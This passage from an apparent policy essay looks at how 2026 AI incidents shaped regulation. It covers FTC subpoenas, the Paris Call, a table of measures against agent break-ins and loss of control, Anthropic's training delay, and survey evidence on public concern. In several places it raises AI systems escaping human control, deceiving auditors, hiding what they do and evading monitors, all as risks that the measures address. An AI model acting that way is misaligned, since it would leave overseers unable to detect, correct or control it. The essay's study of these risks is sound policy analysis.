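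The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency is using its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. That power gives companies a reason to describe their safeguards honestly. It is less suited to a danger that companies openly admit, since Anthropic's chief executive can warn that AI may escape human control without deceiving customers.

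The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, covers more countries but commits its signatories to less. According to The Next Web, they promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The measures differ a great deal in how much they would do about loss of control:

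| Measure | Against break-ins by agents | Against loss of control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the Medicare statistics to a safer website | Helps | No effect | A minister has requested it |
| Fast incident reports | Help victims respond | Help people notice early signs | Australia plans to require them |
| Auditors and internal controls | Help | Help if they also look for deception | Voluntary, with dates set |
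| Evaluators inside companies | Help | Could find a dangerous system before release | OpenAI and Anthropic have promised them |
| A limit on AI improving itself | Little effect | Gives people more time to keep control | Anthropic's chief executive has proposed it |
| Delaying the training of a stronger model | Little effect | Gains a little time | Anthropic has started |

The last two measures are the most direct protection against loss of control, and it is doubtful that the incidents caused them. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development. Its reason is that companies may soon automate AI research, after which systems could improve faster than people can understand or control them. It does not mention any incidents.

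In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. WYSO quotes Coxon as saying that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he denied a safety incident had caused the delay and said the company wanted stronger safeguards first. Smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for some of the delay. He also proposed federal laws that would require risk assessments before each new round of training, testing by government or licensed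 bodies, and evaluators inside companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists two further principles: a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced models.

The incidents led to measures against break-ins, while people who wanted to slow development mostly based their case on what AI might soon be able to do. That fits Wiener's view better than Baum's. But their arguments were years old, and the heads of the leading companies publicly accepted them only after a summer of incidents, an employees' statement and a widely read resignation. These happened too close together for anyone to tell how much each contributed.

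Some experts doubt that companies will keep slowing down when they have more to lose by it. In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, predicts that commercial pressure and fear of China will keep development going. Amodei also says that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law would make every company comply. In Tan's model, a company that slows down alone can lose the prize without making the catastrophe any less likely, which also favors a law that binds every company.

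### Do present harms and extinction compete for attention?

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. If the two compete for attention, concern about everyday incidents could also distract people from loss of control.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the critics' worry in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks increased concern about those risks without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks, whichever headlines they read.

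This is good evidence that people can worry about both present harms and extinction. It is weaker evidence for spillover, meaning that attention to present harms increases support for protection against extinction. The experiments measured people's concern shortly after they had read a few headlines, not how governments decide which bill to pass first.

Competition for time and staff is harder to avoid. The Australian committee's 46 recommendations also cover data centres, their electricity and water, and payment for copyright holders. The government plans to put its safety standards in the same bill as standards for building data centres. Voters who care about electricity prices could help the safety standards pass, or an argument about data centres could delay both sets of standards.

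At Anthropic, dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move. If they spend their time preventing the next break-in, they may have little left to prepare for systems that could hide what they were doing. Some of their work helps with both. A monitor that catches an agent using a stolen access key could also catch a more dangerous system early, if that system can't evade it.
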